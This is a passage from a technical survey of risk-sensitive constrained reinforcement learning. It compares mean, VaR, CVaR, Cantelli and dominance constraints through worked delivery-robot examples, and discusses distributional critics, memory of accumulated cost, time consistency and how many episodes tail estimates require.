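where *Q*(*q*) is the cost that a fraction *q* of episodes stay within, and φ is a weight that is never negative, never falls as *q* rises, and integrates to 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 20 on the worst 5% and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. An even blend of the two gives 20 for A, 210 for B and 17.5 for D, so it separates all three. VaR would need a spike of weight at one point and nothing beyond it, and the rule that the weight may not fall excludes this.

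### Coherence

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot may do. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. A risk measure is coherent if the deposit follows four rules:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost of 5 raises the deposit by 5.
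- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR satisfies every rule except subadditivity. Suppose a firm runs two robots with policy B, and their accidents are independent. Each robot has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one has an accident is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which is more than 0.05, so the pair has a VaR of 400. An agency that set deposits by VaR would require none for each robot separately but 400 for the pair. With CVaR, the deposits would be 400 for each robot separately and 420 for the pair, because both robots have an accident on only 0.25% of days.

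*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* explains that banks care about this because a bank that knows only the VaR of each branch can't work out a safe figure for the whole bank. VaR is subadditive when losses follow a bell curve, but so is almost every other measure, since all of them are then proportional to the standard deviation. The paper compares a risk measure that isn't coherent to a thermometer that doesn't read higher when the air is hotter. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

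They are less sure that subadditivity matters for every robot. A humanoid might incur one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do the two tasks separately, so it's unclear what the sum of two separate deposits would mean. For a single robot, the stronger objection to VaR is that it doesn't measure how bad the accident is.

### A bound from the mean and the variance

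Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. If *C* has mean μ and variance σ², then for any *t* > 0

$$P(C-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

To turn this into a constraint, set *t* = *d* − μ, the distance from the mean to the budget, and require the right-hand side to be at most ε. Rearranging gives

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d.$$

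With ε = 0.05 and a budget of 25, the constraint requires 19σ² to be at most (25 − μ)². A passes because 19σ² is 0 and (25 − μ)² is 25. B fails because 19σ² is 144,400 and (25 − μ)² is also 25. D fails too, although its cost never exceeds 20, because 19σ² is 19 × 25 = 475 and (25 − μ)² is (25 − 15)² = 100.

D fails because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. A robot whose cost was 13.9 on 95% of deliveries and 36.8 on the rest would have the same mean and variance as D, and it would exceed the budget on 5% of deliveries. With a slightly larger variance or higher mean, it could exceed the budget more often.

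The Cantelli constraint therefore violates monotonicity. A's cost is always at least as high as D's, but A satisfies the constraint and D doesn't. If the robot with policy D scraped an extra ten kerbs on each of its low-cost trips, it would have the same costs as A and would satisfy the constraint. Majumdar and Pavone show that the mean plus the variance, which many robotics papers minimise, has the same defect. In their example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A second has a cost of 2 where the first has a cost of 1, and is otherwise identical. The second scores better (3.44 against 3.75, where lower is better), even though its cost is never below the first's.

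In exchange, the constraint needs only two statistics, which one can compute from all the episodes instead of just the worst ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* bases its algorithm, Canary, on this constraint for that reason.

The Cantelli test is the same as requiring μ + 4.36σ to be at most 25, so it can be compared directly with the other measures. Figures in bold mark failures.

| Requirement | A | B | D |
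|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| VaR at most 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| CVaR at most 25 | 20 | **400** | 20 |
| Cantelli bound at most 25 | 20 | **400** | **36.8** |
| Mean excess over 25 at most 0.5 | 0 | **18.75** | 0 |
| Highest cost at most 25 | 20 | **400** | 20 |

Any policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test, because the Cantelli bound is the highest CVaR possible for a distribution with that mean and variance. Any policy that passes the CVaR test also passes the VaR test, because CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of costs and VaR is the lowest cost in that 5%. Neither converse holds, since D passes the CVaR test but fails the Cantelli test, and B passes the VaR test but fails the CVaR test.

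CVaR is also never below the mean, so a CVaR constraint makes a mean constraint with the same budget redundant. A VaR constraint doesn't, because VaR can be below the mean. If B's accidents cost 1,000, its mean cost would be 50 and its VaR would still be 0.

### A limit that must always hold

The strictest requirement is P(*C* ≤ 25) = 1, which A and D satisfy. Any nonzero probability of exceeding 25 violates it, so a one-in-a-billion accident counts as much as B's. In an environment where any action might go wrong, there may be no policy that satisfies it.

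A limit on total cost is simple to apply step by step when costs are never negative. Wachi and colleagues show that the total then stays within the budget exactly when each step's cost is no larger than the remaining budget, so a robot that keeps a running total can check one step at a time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares an absolute limit on damage with a limit on mean damage in a small problem. Each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the gains. With an absolute limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. With a mean limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, without counting its moves. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the absolute limit does not reduce average reward here, though it does require the agent to count. The policy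 that doesn't count exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of episodes and 20 units in about 2%.

An absolute limit and the Cantelli constraint can each allow policies that the other rules out. D stays within the absolute limit but fails the Cantelli test. A robot with a cost of 100 on three deliveries in a thousand and zero on the rest passes the Cantelli test, because 568 is less than 610, but exceeds the absolute limit.

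### Dominance over a reference policy

First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions instead of single numbers. One policy dominates another if, for every cost threshold, it is no more likely than the other to exceed it. D dominates A because A always exceeds thresholds below 20, while D exceeds those from 10 up to 20 either half the time or never. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to cost more than 10 and B is more likely to cost more than 100.

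Chittepu and colleagues propose, as a safety requirement, that a language model trained with reinforcement learning should dominate the model from before that training. If one policy dominates another, the mean, VaR, CVaR and every spectral risk measure of its cost are no higher, so the designer needn't choose among them. The drawback is that dominance only compares a policy with a reference. B dominates a robot that always incurs a cost of 500, yet B still has a serious accident on one delivery in twenty.

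Strict dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so Chittepu and colleagues replace it with a score. At each quantile, they take the amount by which the new policy's cost is lower than the reference's, count zero where it is higher, and average the results. Training must keep the score above a minimum. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove dominance. With A as the reference, D scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B scores 0.95 × 20 = 19. A minimum of 10 would therefore admit B and exclude D, although D dominates A and B does not.

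They also let the designer weight the quantiles. If only the worst 5% count, B's score falls to 0. Another option is to limit the opposite gap, the average amount by which the new policy's cost exceeds the reference's. This gap is 19 for B and 0 for D. It is zero exactly when, at every quantile, the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference's.

### Which outcomes go into the distribution

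A CVaR constraint also depends on which outcomes the designer pools. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compute a CVaR for each starting state and average the results. They describe this as the cautious choice because the result is at least as high as the CVaR of the average cost. But it is laxer than pooling all episodes. Suppose one address in twenty always costs 400 and the others always cost 0. The CVaR at each address is its fixed cost, so the average over addresses is 20, which is within the budget. If the designer pools all deliveries, the CVaR is 400.

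A delivery's total cost also doesn't distinguish twenty scraped kerbs with a cost of 1 each from one collision with a cost of 20. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies the risk measure to single time steps instead. If a delivery takes 100 steps, the average cost over its worst five steps is 1 for the scraped kerbs and 4 for the collision. But because this approach pools steps from all deliveries, it doesn't show whether the bad steps fall in the same delivery.

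Whether a plan satisfies a CVaR constraint can also depend on when it is assessed. Suppose a robot's trips always cost 25 in dry weather, while in wet weather 1% of trips cost 125 and the rest cost nothing. Each kind of weather is equally likely. Once the weather is known, the CVaR is 25 in either case, so the robot passes. The evening before, when the weather is still unknown, the worst 5% of all trips consists of 0.5% that cost 125 and 4.5% that cost 25, so the CVaR is 35. The designer would therefore reject the plan in the evening but accept it the next morning in either weather. Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of time consistency. They recommend applying a one-step risk measure repeatedly, from the last step back to the first, but concede that the result is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total cost.

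All of these constraints can also apply to the return, where the worst outcomes are in the low tail. A robot that earns 4.5 on 95% of trips and −5.5 on the 5% when it loses the parcel has a mean return of 4, but an average of −5.5 over its worst 5%. A cost signal that records only collisions would not include the lost parcels. Zhang and Weng allow constraints on the CVaR of the reward and on its variance, and Lee and colleagues constrain the worst rewards per step. A limit on variance rules out unusually good deliveries as well as bad ones.

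### Is a mean constraint inadequate for safety?

A policy such as B can satisfy a constraint on the mean, but this counts against using the mean only if training sometimes produces such policies. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that an optimal policy for a CMDP may mix rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. Whether it does depends on the task. If recklessness brings no extra reward, optimisation does not favour B over A.

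The next step is a moral assumption, and the one people can most reasonably dispute, that 95 harmless deliveries don't make up for five bad ones. If cost were money and the operator were insured, they would, and the mean would be the right measure. A defender of the mean can also argue that if B seems unacceptable, 400 is too low a cost to assign to each accident. At 1,000, B's mean cost is 50 and it fails. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs this way easily turns into "cost function hacking" and can make the robot behave irrationally. Their warning applies most strongly when the harm comes from the total. For example, a battery runs flat because of everything the robot did that day, so no fixed cost per step captures the harm of running out. When the harm is a single event, such as a collision, assigning it a better cost may well be enough.

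Finally, the replacement has to be worth the reward it gives up. Wachi and colleagues write that constraints which must hold with certainty usually reduce reward. In one test in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, an agent crossed a frozen lake and incurred a cost for each icy tile, with a 2% limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. The Cantelli method earned an average reward of 0.67 and a CVaR method 0.93, but 87% of the Cantelli runs met the limit, compared with 53% of the CVaR runs. Some of the lost reward came from runs that were more cautious than even the Cantelli constraint required. However, Moghimi and Ávila Pires note that earlier attempts at stricter constraints had improved results on benchmarks that score only mean cost. A stricter constraint can't improve the best permitted policy, but training rarely finds that policy, and the constraint may lead training to a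 better policy than it would otherwise reach.

The choice of ε is a value judgement. B's CVaR is 400 for any ε up to 0.05, 200 for ε = 0.1 and 25 for ε = 0.8, so a designer can make B pass by choosing a large enough ε. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* also finds no natural choice among the spectral measures, and leaves it to the investor's attitude to risk. In robotics, the people at risk are often pedestrians who had no part in choosing ε. Constraining the mean is also a value judgement, because the mean is the CVaR at ε = 1.

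A tail constraint can also favour the more harmful of two robots. A robot with a cost of 24 on every delivery passes every test in the table, but does 24,000 units of harm over 1,000 deliveries. A robot with a cost of 200 on 1% of deliveries and zero on the rest does about 2,000 units over the same number, but fails the CVaR test because its CVaR is 40. When small harms are frequent and add up, the mean is the better guide. A designer who cares about both total harm and rare large harms can impose a low budget on the mean and a higher one on CVaR.

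Whether a policy meets the constraint also depends on the unit being assessed. Suppose a company makes 10,000 independent deliveries a day with policy B. The total daily cost is close to 200,000, and its CVaR is about 218,000, or 21.8 per delivery. B therefore meets a CVaR limit of 25 per delivery when the company assesses whole days, but not when it assesses single deliveries, for which the CVaR is 400. The company's accountant needs the daily total, but the risk to a person in the robot's path comes from a single delivery.

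### Randomness and ignorance

All the figures so far assume that the designer knows the cost distribution. Suppose instead that a robot has a 5% chance of containing a software fault. If it has the fault, every delivery costs 400. Otherwise, every delivery costs 0. For the next delivery, this robot has the same cost distribution as B, with a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 400. Over 1,000 deliveries, B costs about 20,000, but this robot costs either nothing or 400,000. A single test delivery would show whether this robot has the fault, but no amount of testing would reduce the randomness in B.

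Coherent risk measures relate to this kind of ignorance because, by a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite, every coherent measure equals the highest mean cost over some set of possible distributions. For CVaR with ε = 0.05, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the designer assumed. In the worst of these distributions, B's accidents happen on every trip, which again gives 400. But the factor of 20 comes from ε, not from evidence about how wrong the designer might be. It also can't account for an accident that the designer never thought of, because the assumed probability of that accident is zero, and 20 times zero is zero. A's CVaR therefore remains 20 even if the real robot has a fault that nobody has seen.

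A high-confidence constraint instead requires showing with, say, 95% confidence that the mean cost is within the budget, using a limited number of test deliveries. Collecting enough evidence takes time, because a robot that has an accident on 3% of its trips still has a 5% chance of completing 100 test deliveries without one. But B would pass after enough tests, because its true mean cost is 20.

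## Learning the distribution of total cost

The comparison of policies A, B and D assumed that their cost distributions were known. A training algorithm has to estimate the distribution from episodes, and the distribution changes with each policy update. A distributional critic helps with the tail because it predicts how likely each future cost is, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the mean.

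### A Bellman equation for distributions

Suppose the parcel robot turns into an alley and scrapes a kerb, at a cost of 1. Nine times out of ten the alley leads to an empty street, and the rest of the trip costs nothing. Otherwise it leads to a market, where the robot has an even chance of knocking someone over, at a cost of 40. An ordinary critic learns only the average cost of the turn, 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 3, while a distributional critic learns that the cost is 1 with probability 0.95 and 41 with probability 0.05.

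The rule that such a critic learns from is the distributional Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}c(s,a)+\gamma\,Z(S',A').$$

Here *Z*(*s*, *a*) is the random total cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards, and *S*′ and *A*′ are the next state and action. The *D* means that both sides have the same distribution. To find the distribution for the current state, we mix the distributions for the possible next states and actions according to their probabilities, then multiply every cost by γ and add the cost of the current step. With γ = 0.9, the collision in the market would count as 36, and the bad outcome would total 37. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

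Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, for a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly makes any first guess converge to the true distribution. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form sorts the outcomes of both distributions from lowest to highest and averages the gaps. For example, the distance between A (always 20) and D (10 or 20) is 5. Each round multiplies the largest distance over all states and actions by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the error remains after 500 rounds. Even a small distance may not be accurate enough for a tail constraint. If a critic's distance from the true distribution is 1 and the whole error lies in the worst 5% of outcomes, its CVaR is off by 20.

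The proof doesn't cover a policy that changes in response to the critic. Bellemare and colleagues show that the mean still converges in that case, but the distribution may not, since several optimal policies can have the same mean and different distributions. A and B both cost 20 on average, so an algorithm that chooses by the mean and breaks ties arbitrarily could switch between them forever. The CVaR would then jump between 20 and 400 while an ordinary critic's prediction stayed at 20.

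Bellemare and colleagues also stress that *Z* describes the randomness of outcomes, not uncertainty about the environment, such as whether the robot has an undiscovered software fault.

### Quantile regression

A network has to describe the distribution with a limited number of outputs. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) uses *N* costs, each representing an equal share of the episodes. With ten outputs, the lowest is the median cost of the tenth of episodes with the lowest costs, and the highest is the median cost of the tenth with the highest costs, which is the 0.95 quantile of the whole distribution.

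Quantile regression trains each output separately. The output for the 0.9 quantile, for example, estimates the cost that nine episodes in ten stay within. When a sampled cost is above the current estimate, the estimate moves up by 0.9 of a step, and when it is below, the estimate moves down by 0.1 of a step, regardless of how far apart the two are. If 20% of episodes cost more than the estimate, then over 100 episodes the upward moves total 20 × 0.9 = 18 steps and the downward moves total 80 × 0.1 = 8, so the estimate rises. If only 5% cost more, the totals are 4.5 and 9.5, and it falls. The estimate settles where 10% of the samples lie above it, because the upward and downward moves then balance (10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1).

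These moves follow the slope of the loss

$$\rho_\tau(u)=u\,\big(\tau-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big),$$

where τ is the quantile level, *u* is the sample minus the estimate, and the bold 1 equals one when *u* is negative and zero otherwise. (The accompanying sentence in the paper swaps the two weights, but the formula is right.)

A critic can get samples before the episode ends by adding the cost of the step just taken to each of its *N* discounted predictions for the next state. Zhang and Weng compare every prediction for the current state with every one of these samples, which gives *N*² comparisons per step. Dabney and colleagues prove that this kind of update converges for a fixed policy, even though *N* equally likely costs can only approximate the distribution. A smoothed version of their loss raised the median score on a set of Atari games by 33% over the best earlier distributional method.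 But the agent chose actions by the mean of the predicted distribution, so the scores aren't evidence that the predicted tails were accurate.

The number of outputs limits how accurately the critic can represent the tail. With 20 outputs, only the top one falls in the worst 5%, at the 0.975 quantile. If 2% of trips have a total cost of 400 and the rest have zero, the true CVaR is 160, but this output converges to 0. If 3% of trips have a total cost of 400, the true CVaR is 240, but the output converges to 400. With 100 outputs, five fall in the tail, and their average is correct in both cases.

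### Fixed locations and bell curves

C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead fixes 51 evenly spaced values and learns the probability of each. The Bellman update shifts and shrinks the distribution, so its values usually land between the fixed ones. *Stop Regressing* (2024) explains that the algorithm then divides each value's probability between the two nearest fixed values. If these are 10 and 20, a cost of 13 gives 70% of its probability to 10 and 30% to 20. In the version that *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, the network then adjusts its probabilities to reduce their KL divergence from the resulting target distribution.

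This division preserves the mean but stretches the tail, raising the CVaR of a guaranteed cost of 13 from 13 to 20. Closer spacing reduces the error. The designer must also choose the range in advance. If it ends at 100, the critic can't represent an accident that costs 400. Quantile outputs can move to any value, which is one reason Dabney and colleagues prefer them.

An older method learns only two parameters, the centre and width of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or Laplace distribution. According to Dabney and colleagues, Morimura and colleagues (2010) used this method and showed that it was enough for risk-sensitive learning. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) uses a Gaussian critic for simulated driving. The critic's variance has its own Bellman equation. If the cost of the present step is certain, the variance at the current state is γ² times the sum of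 the average variance at the next state and the variance of the next state's mean.

For Gaussian costs and ε = 0.05, CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. This gives B a CVaR of about 200, half the true value, and D a CVaR of 25.3 instead of 20. With a budget of 25, the Gaussian critic would wrongly reject D. Tang and colleagues also print the formula with the worst fraction where the standard version has the corresponding point on the bell curve. With ε = 0.05, the result is the average of the worst 52% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%. This may only be a notation error, but a program that followed the printed formula would be far less cautious than its setting implied.

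*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports how far the tail of a cost distribution can depart from a Gaussian. In a task where a four-legged robot has a limited battery, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost of the trained policies. If costs were Gaussian, about one episode in a billion would exceed such a budget. The actual rate was about 0.2%, roughly two million times higher. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape, gives an upper bound of 2.6%. The Gaussian underestimate is dangerous because it makes the policy look safer than it is, whereas Cantelli's overestimate only reduces reward.

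### Why a tail constraint needs memory

Even a perfect critic is of limited use if the policy can't condition on the cost incurred so far. Suppose a robot makes a delivery in two steps. The first step has a cost of 0 or 20, with equal probability. The robot then chooses between a slow route, with a reward of 1 and no cost, and a fast route, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 20. The total cost must never exceed 25.

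A robot that remembers the first cost can go fast when that cost was 0 and slow when it was 20, and it gets an average reward of 2. A robot without memory can't tell these situations apart. If it ever goes fast, it will sometimes do so after a first cost of 20 and reach a total cost of 40. To avoid this, it must always go slow, and it gets a reward of 1.

With a mean budget of 25, memory brings no extra reward. The first step costs 10 on average, so the robot can go fast 75% of the time, for a mean cost of 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 and a mean reward of 2.5. If it ignores the first cost, it exceeds 25 in 37.5% of episodes. A robot with memory could go fast after every free first step and after half of the others. It would earn the same mean reward at the same mean cost and exceed 25 in only 25% of episodes, but the two policies are equally good under the mean constraint.

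The next table gives the best mean reward under four limits, with ε = 0.05.

| Limit on total cost | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CVaR at most 25 | 1.05 | 2.025 |
| Never above 25 | 1 | 2 |

### The running total as part of the state

The usual remedy is state augmentation, which adds a summary of the past to the state. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trace it to Xu and Mannor (2011), who added the accumulated reward in order to satisfy probability constraints. Sootla and colleagues' Sauté RL adds the remaining budget.

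Many constraints on the distribution fit one general form, the utility-constrained problem of Kadota and colleagues (2006):

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[f(G)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[g(G)]\le 0.$$

Here *G* lists an episode's total reward and total cost, and *f* and *g* are functions that the designer chooses. To limit the mean excess of the total cost *C* over 25 to 0.5, the designer sets *f* to the total reward and *g* to max(0, *C* − 25) − 0.5. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say that Kadota and colleagues studied whether optimal policies exist, but that those policies are hard to learn because they depend on the whole history.

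Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show that for many such objectives a single extra quantity, the stock, can replace the history. For costs, the stock *z* starts at a value that the designer chooses and changes at each step by the rule

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t+c_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

If the stock starts at minus the budget, it shows how far the total cost is above or below the budget. Without discounting, a robot with a budget of 25 starts at −25. If its first step costs 20, its stock rises to −5, and the fast route, which costs another 20, would raise it to 15, or 15 over budget. If the first step is free, the fast route would raise the stock only to −5, or 5 under budget.

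Dividing by γ keeps the comparison valid when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the stock after a first cost of 20 is −5/0.9 = −5.56, and a second cost of 20 would bring the sum to 14.44. The discounted total from the start is 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38, which is 13 over the budget of 25, and 13/0.9 is also 14.44. So the stock plus the cost still to come equals the final excess multiplied by a factor that depends only on time. A distributional critic predicts the distribution of the cost still to come, and adding the stock gives the distribution of the whole episode's excess.

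That factor must not alter which policy is best. In the form that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite, the guarantee covers utilities that scale with their input and have no jumps. Mean excess qualifies, but the probability of exceeding the budget does not, because it jumps at the budget. Without the stock, only linear and exponential utilities have optimal policies that depend on the current state alone. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also vary the starting stock during training, so that the designer can later change the budget without retraining.

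Once the state includes the running total cost, a limit on mean excess is an ordinary constraint on the mean of a cost incurred at the end of the episode. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues then applies under the same conditions as before. A CVaR limit takes the same form for each fixed threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so the remaining step is to search over η.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state and subtract λ times the total cost from the reward of every episode that exceeds the budget. In the two-step example, the robot compares 3 − 40λ with 1 after a bad first step, so any λ above 0.05 makes it go slow. They also derive a value of λ that is always large enough to satisfy a probability constraint. With a 5% limit it is 0.8 here,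 sixteen times more than necessary. Such a margin does no harm in this example, but Jiang and colleagues lower λ during training, because a heavy penalty can make the policy too cautious. (The limit they call CVaR is a limit on mean excess.)

Computing the variance also requires the running total. Without discounting, the square of the total cost is the sum over steps of *c*² + 2*yc*, where *c* is the cost of the step and *y* is the total cost before it. A collision with a cost of 20 adds 400 to the square if it is the first, and 400 + 2 × 20 × 20 = 1,200 if it is the second. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* therefore adds *y* and the current discount to the state.

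The disadvantage of augmentation is that the policy must learn what to do at every combination of state and past cost, including those it rarely encounters. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that many CVaR methods therefore use policies without memory, which are simpler and have worked well in practice. The table shows how much worse a policy without memory can perform in an unfavourable case.

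### The whole episode or the cost still to come

A critic predicts from the current state onward, so it is easy to constrain the CVaR of the remaining cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires list two algorithms by Yang and colleagues (2021, 2023) that do this. This constraint can differ a lot from a limit on the cost of the whole episode. At the second step of the example, the fast route has a remaining cost of 20 whatever happened before, so it always passes a limit of 25, even though half of the episodes total 40. The same check at the first step would cover the whole delivery and fail, but a method that averages over all visited states gives the first state little weight. Tang and colleagues average the CVaR of the remaining return in this way.

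They also warn against the shortcut of training a critic for one policy and then always taking the action with the best predicted tail. The critic predicts the costs if the robot follows the old policy after that action, but the robot keeps choosing actions by their predicted tails instead.

Adding the stock restores the past cost, but CVaR is still not time-consistent. The best policy with memory under the CVaR limit in the table goes fast after 2.5% of bad first steps, so 1.25% of all episodes cost 40 and the worst 5% average exactly 25. But once the first step has cost 20, the CVaR of the total is 30, so the plan that was acceptable at the start breaks the limit. The robot has to keep to its original plan anyway, which economists call precommitment.

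One could instead change the worst fraction, ε, during an episode. All the episodes in the worst 5% have a first cost of 20, and they make up 10% of the episodes with that first cost. Setting ε = 0.1 after a first cost of 20 therefore gives a CVaR of 25 again. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof by Godin (2016) that, under technical conditions, changing the fraction can make a CVaR plan consistent in general, but adds that the right sequence of fractions is hard to derive. Some algorithms split the problem into steps by tracking the fraction instead of the cost. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates why such algorithms have failed in recent tests.

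Dynamic risk measures, the repeated one-step measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend, avoid the inconsistency:

$$\rho\big(c_0+\gamma\,\rho(c_1+\gamma\,\rho(c_2+\cdots))\big).$$

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that a dynamic risk measure has a practical advantage, since an optimal policy needs no memory of past costs. But the measure becomes more conservative as the number of steps grows. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 20 with probability 0.05. The CVaR of the total cost at the 5% level is about 45. The dynamic measure gives 200 because it assumes the worst 5% at every step, even though the probability of ten bad steps in a row is about one in ten trillion.

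*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) argues that people usually care about the risk of the whole process, and that dynamic measures are short-sighted and hard to estimate. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) also notes that consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only if the optimal policy is unique. If the designer's limit applies to whole deliveries, the CVaR of a delivery's total cost is the right quantity. A dynamic measure makes more sense when someone can stop the robot partway through a delivery and repeatedly decides whether it may continue.

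### How many episodes the tail requires

Suppose 1% of episodes exceed the budget and the algorithm observes 100 of them. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/100), or 0.995 percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself. About 37% of such batches contain no violations, and 26% contain two or more. If the permitted rate is also 1%, the multiplier would fall after a batch with no violations and rise after a batch with two or more, even though the policy was the same. The algorithm would need 9,900 episodes to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate.

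A CVaR estimate has the same difficulty, because with ε = 0.01 it depends on the single worst episode in 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* compares three estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value. For *N* episodes, it grows in proportion to

- 1/(*pN*) for the observed rate of violations, where *p* is the true rate;
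- 1/(ε*N*) for CVaR;
- 1/(*fN*) for the Cantelli constraint, where *f* is the probability that an episode has any cost at all.

The same rates hold for the gradients that update the policy. With 1,000 episodes, *p* = ε = 0.02, and a robot that incurs some cost on every trip, the relative errors are about 22%, 22% and 3%, ignoring constants. Only the first two grow as ε shrinks. Measurements over 30 training runs on the frozen lake followed this pattern, even though the algorithms there used critics, which the proof does not cover.

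The advantage requires *f* to be larger than ε, and for policy B both are 0.05. When a robot has rare accidents and otherwise no cost, estimates of the mean and variance depend on the same few episodes as the CVaR, so the Cantelli constraint is no easier to estimate. The constants can matter as much as *f*. Suppose a robot's trips cost 2 in 99% of cases and 400 in the rest. Every trip has a cost, so *f* is 1, but the accidents supply nearly all of the mean squared cost, and its relative error over 100 episodes is again about 100%. The proof assumes a fixed bound on how far a few episodes can dominate in this way. The advantage is therefore more likely to hold for harms that build up gradually, such as battery use, than for the rare collisions that motivate many tail constraints.

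A distributional critic makes better use of the data because it learns from every time step and can generalize from one crossing to similar ones, but it still has few accidents to learn from. At the 0.99 quantile, each ordinary sample lowers the estimate by 0.01 times the step size and each rare one raises it by 0.99 times the step size, so one accident raises the estimate as much as 99 ordinary trips lower it.

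### Using more of each batch

A policy-gradient method for CVaR updates the policy only from the worst fraction of episodes. With ε = 0.05, it discards 95 of every 100 episodes, including all the good ones. Luo and Delage also describe a case in which the update vanishes. The method weights each of the worst episodes by the difference between its outcome and the VaR. Suppose 10% of trips end in an accident and cost 400. Then the worst 5% all cost 400, the VaR is also 400, and every weight is zero. More data would not help, because the CVaR stays at 400 even when the accident rate falls from 10% to 6%. The mean excess over 25 falls from 37.5 to 22.5, so using it as the objective would still reward the improvement.

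Luo and Delage review several remedies. Kim and Min (2024) train a predictor of whether an episode will end in the tail, and weight each step's reward by that probability. Mead and colleagues (2025) cap the return at an estimate of its VaR and divide the capped return among the steps. With a cap of 5, two rewards of 3 count as 3 and 2. Every episode then contributes to the update, but the method depends on a good estimate of the VaR. Luo and colleagues (2024) had earlier mixed a cautious policy with one that maximises the mean return. This works mainly where both policies would take the same action in most states.

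Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels within the tail. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a Bellman-type equation for choosing actions, so a critic can learn it from every step of every episode. Their objective is a weighted sum of the CVaR and the average VaR over the tail. The two are equal when computed exactly, so the sum has the same optimum as CVaR alone, but the second term also lets the policy learn from the good episodes. They report that the method learned substantially faster than plain CVaR gradients in tasks where they could verify cautious behaviour. However, the method maximises the low tail of the reward without a constraint. A constrained algorithm would still have to measure the CVaR of the cost to set its multiplier.

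None of these methods can learn from an accident that is missing from the data. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) address this by sampling dangerous situations more often than they normally occur. According to Luo and Delage, this requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness, which designers have in a simulator but rarely on a real street.

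## Algorithms that enforce constraints on the cost distribution

To make a policy safe, the training algorithm has to use the critic's prediction of the tail of the cost distribution to change the policy. Many algorithms do this with a multiplier, which raises the penalty on risk while the policy violates the constraint. Others calculate before each update how far the policy can move without violating the constraint.

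### Safety Gymnasium

Researchers test many of these algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that Ji and colleagues released in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a small robot (Point or Car) drives to a series of targets, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in a circle. Each robot does these four jobs at two levels of difficulty, which gives 16 tasks. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area or hits an obstacle. In CarGoal2, for example, the cost is the sum of separate penalties for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. In the six velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as an ant or a humanoid earn reward by running, and each time step above a speed limit has a cost of 1.

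The usual cost budget is 25 per episode, which allows an average of 25 steps above the speed limit in a velocity task. The standard comparison is to check whether each algorithm's mean cost is within the budget and then rank the algorithms by return. A thinner cost tail does not by itself improve an algorithm's rank, so evaluating tail constraints requires a separate measurement of the tail.

### A multiplier on the predicted tail

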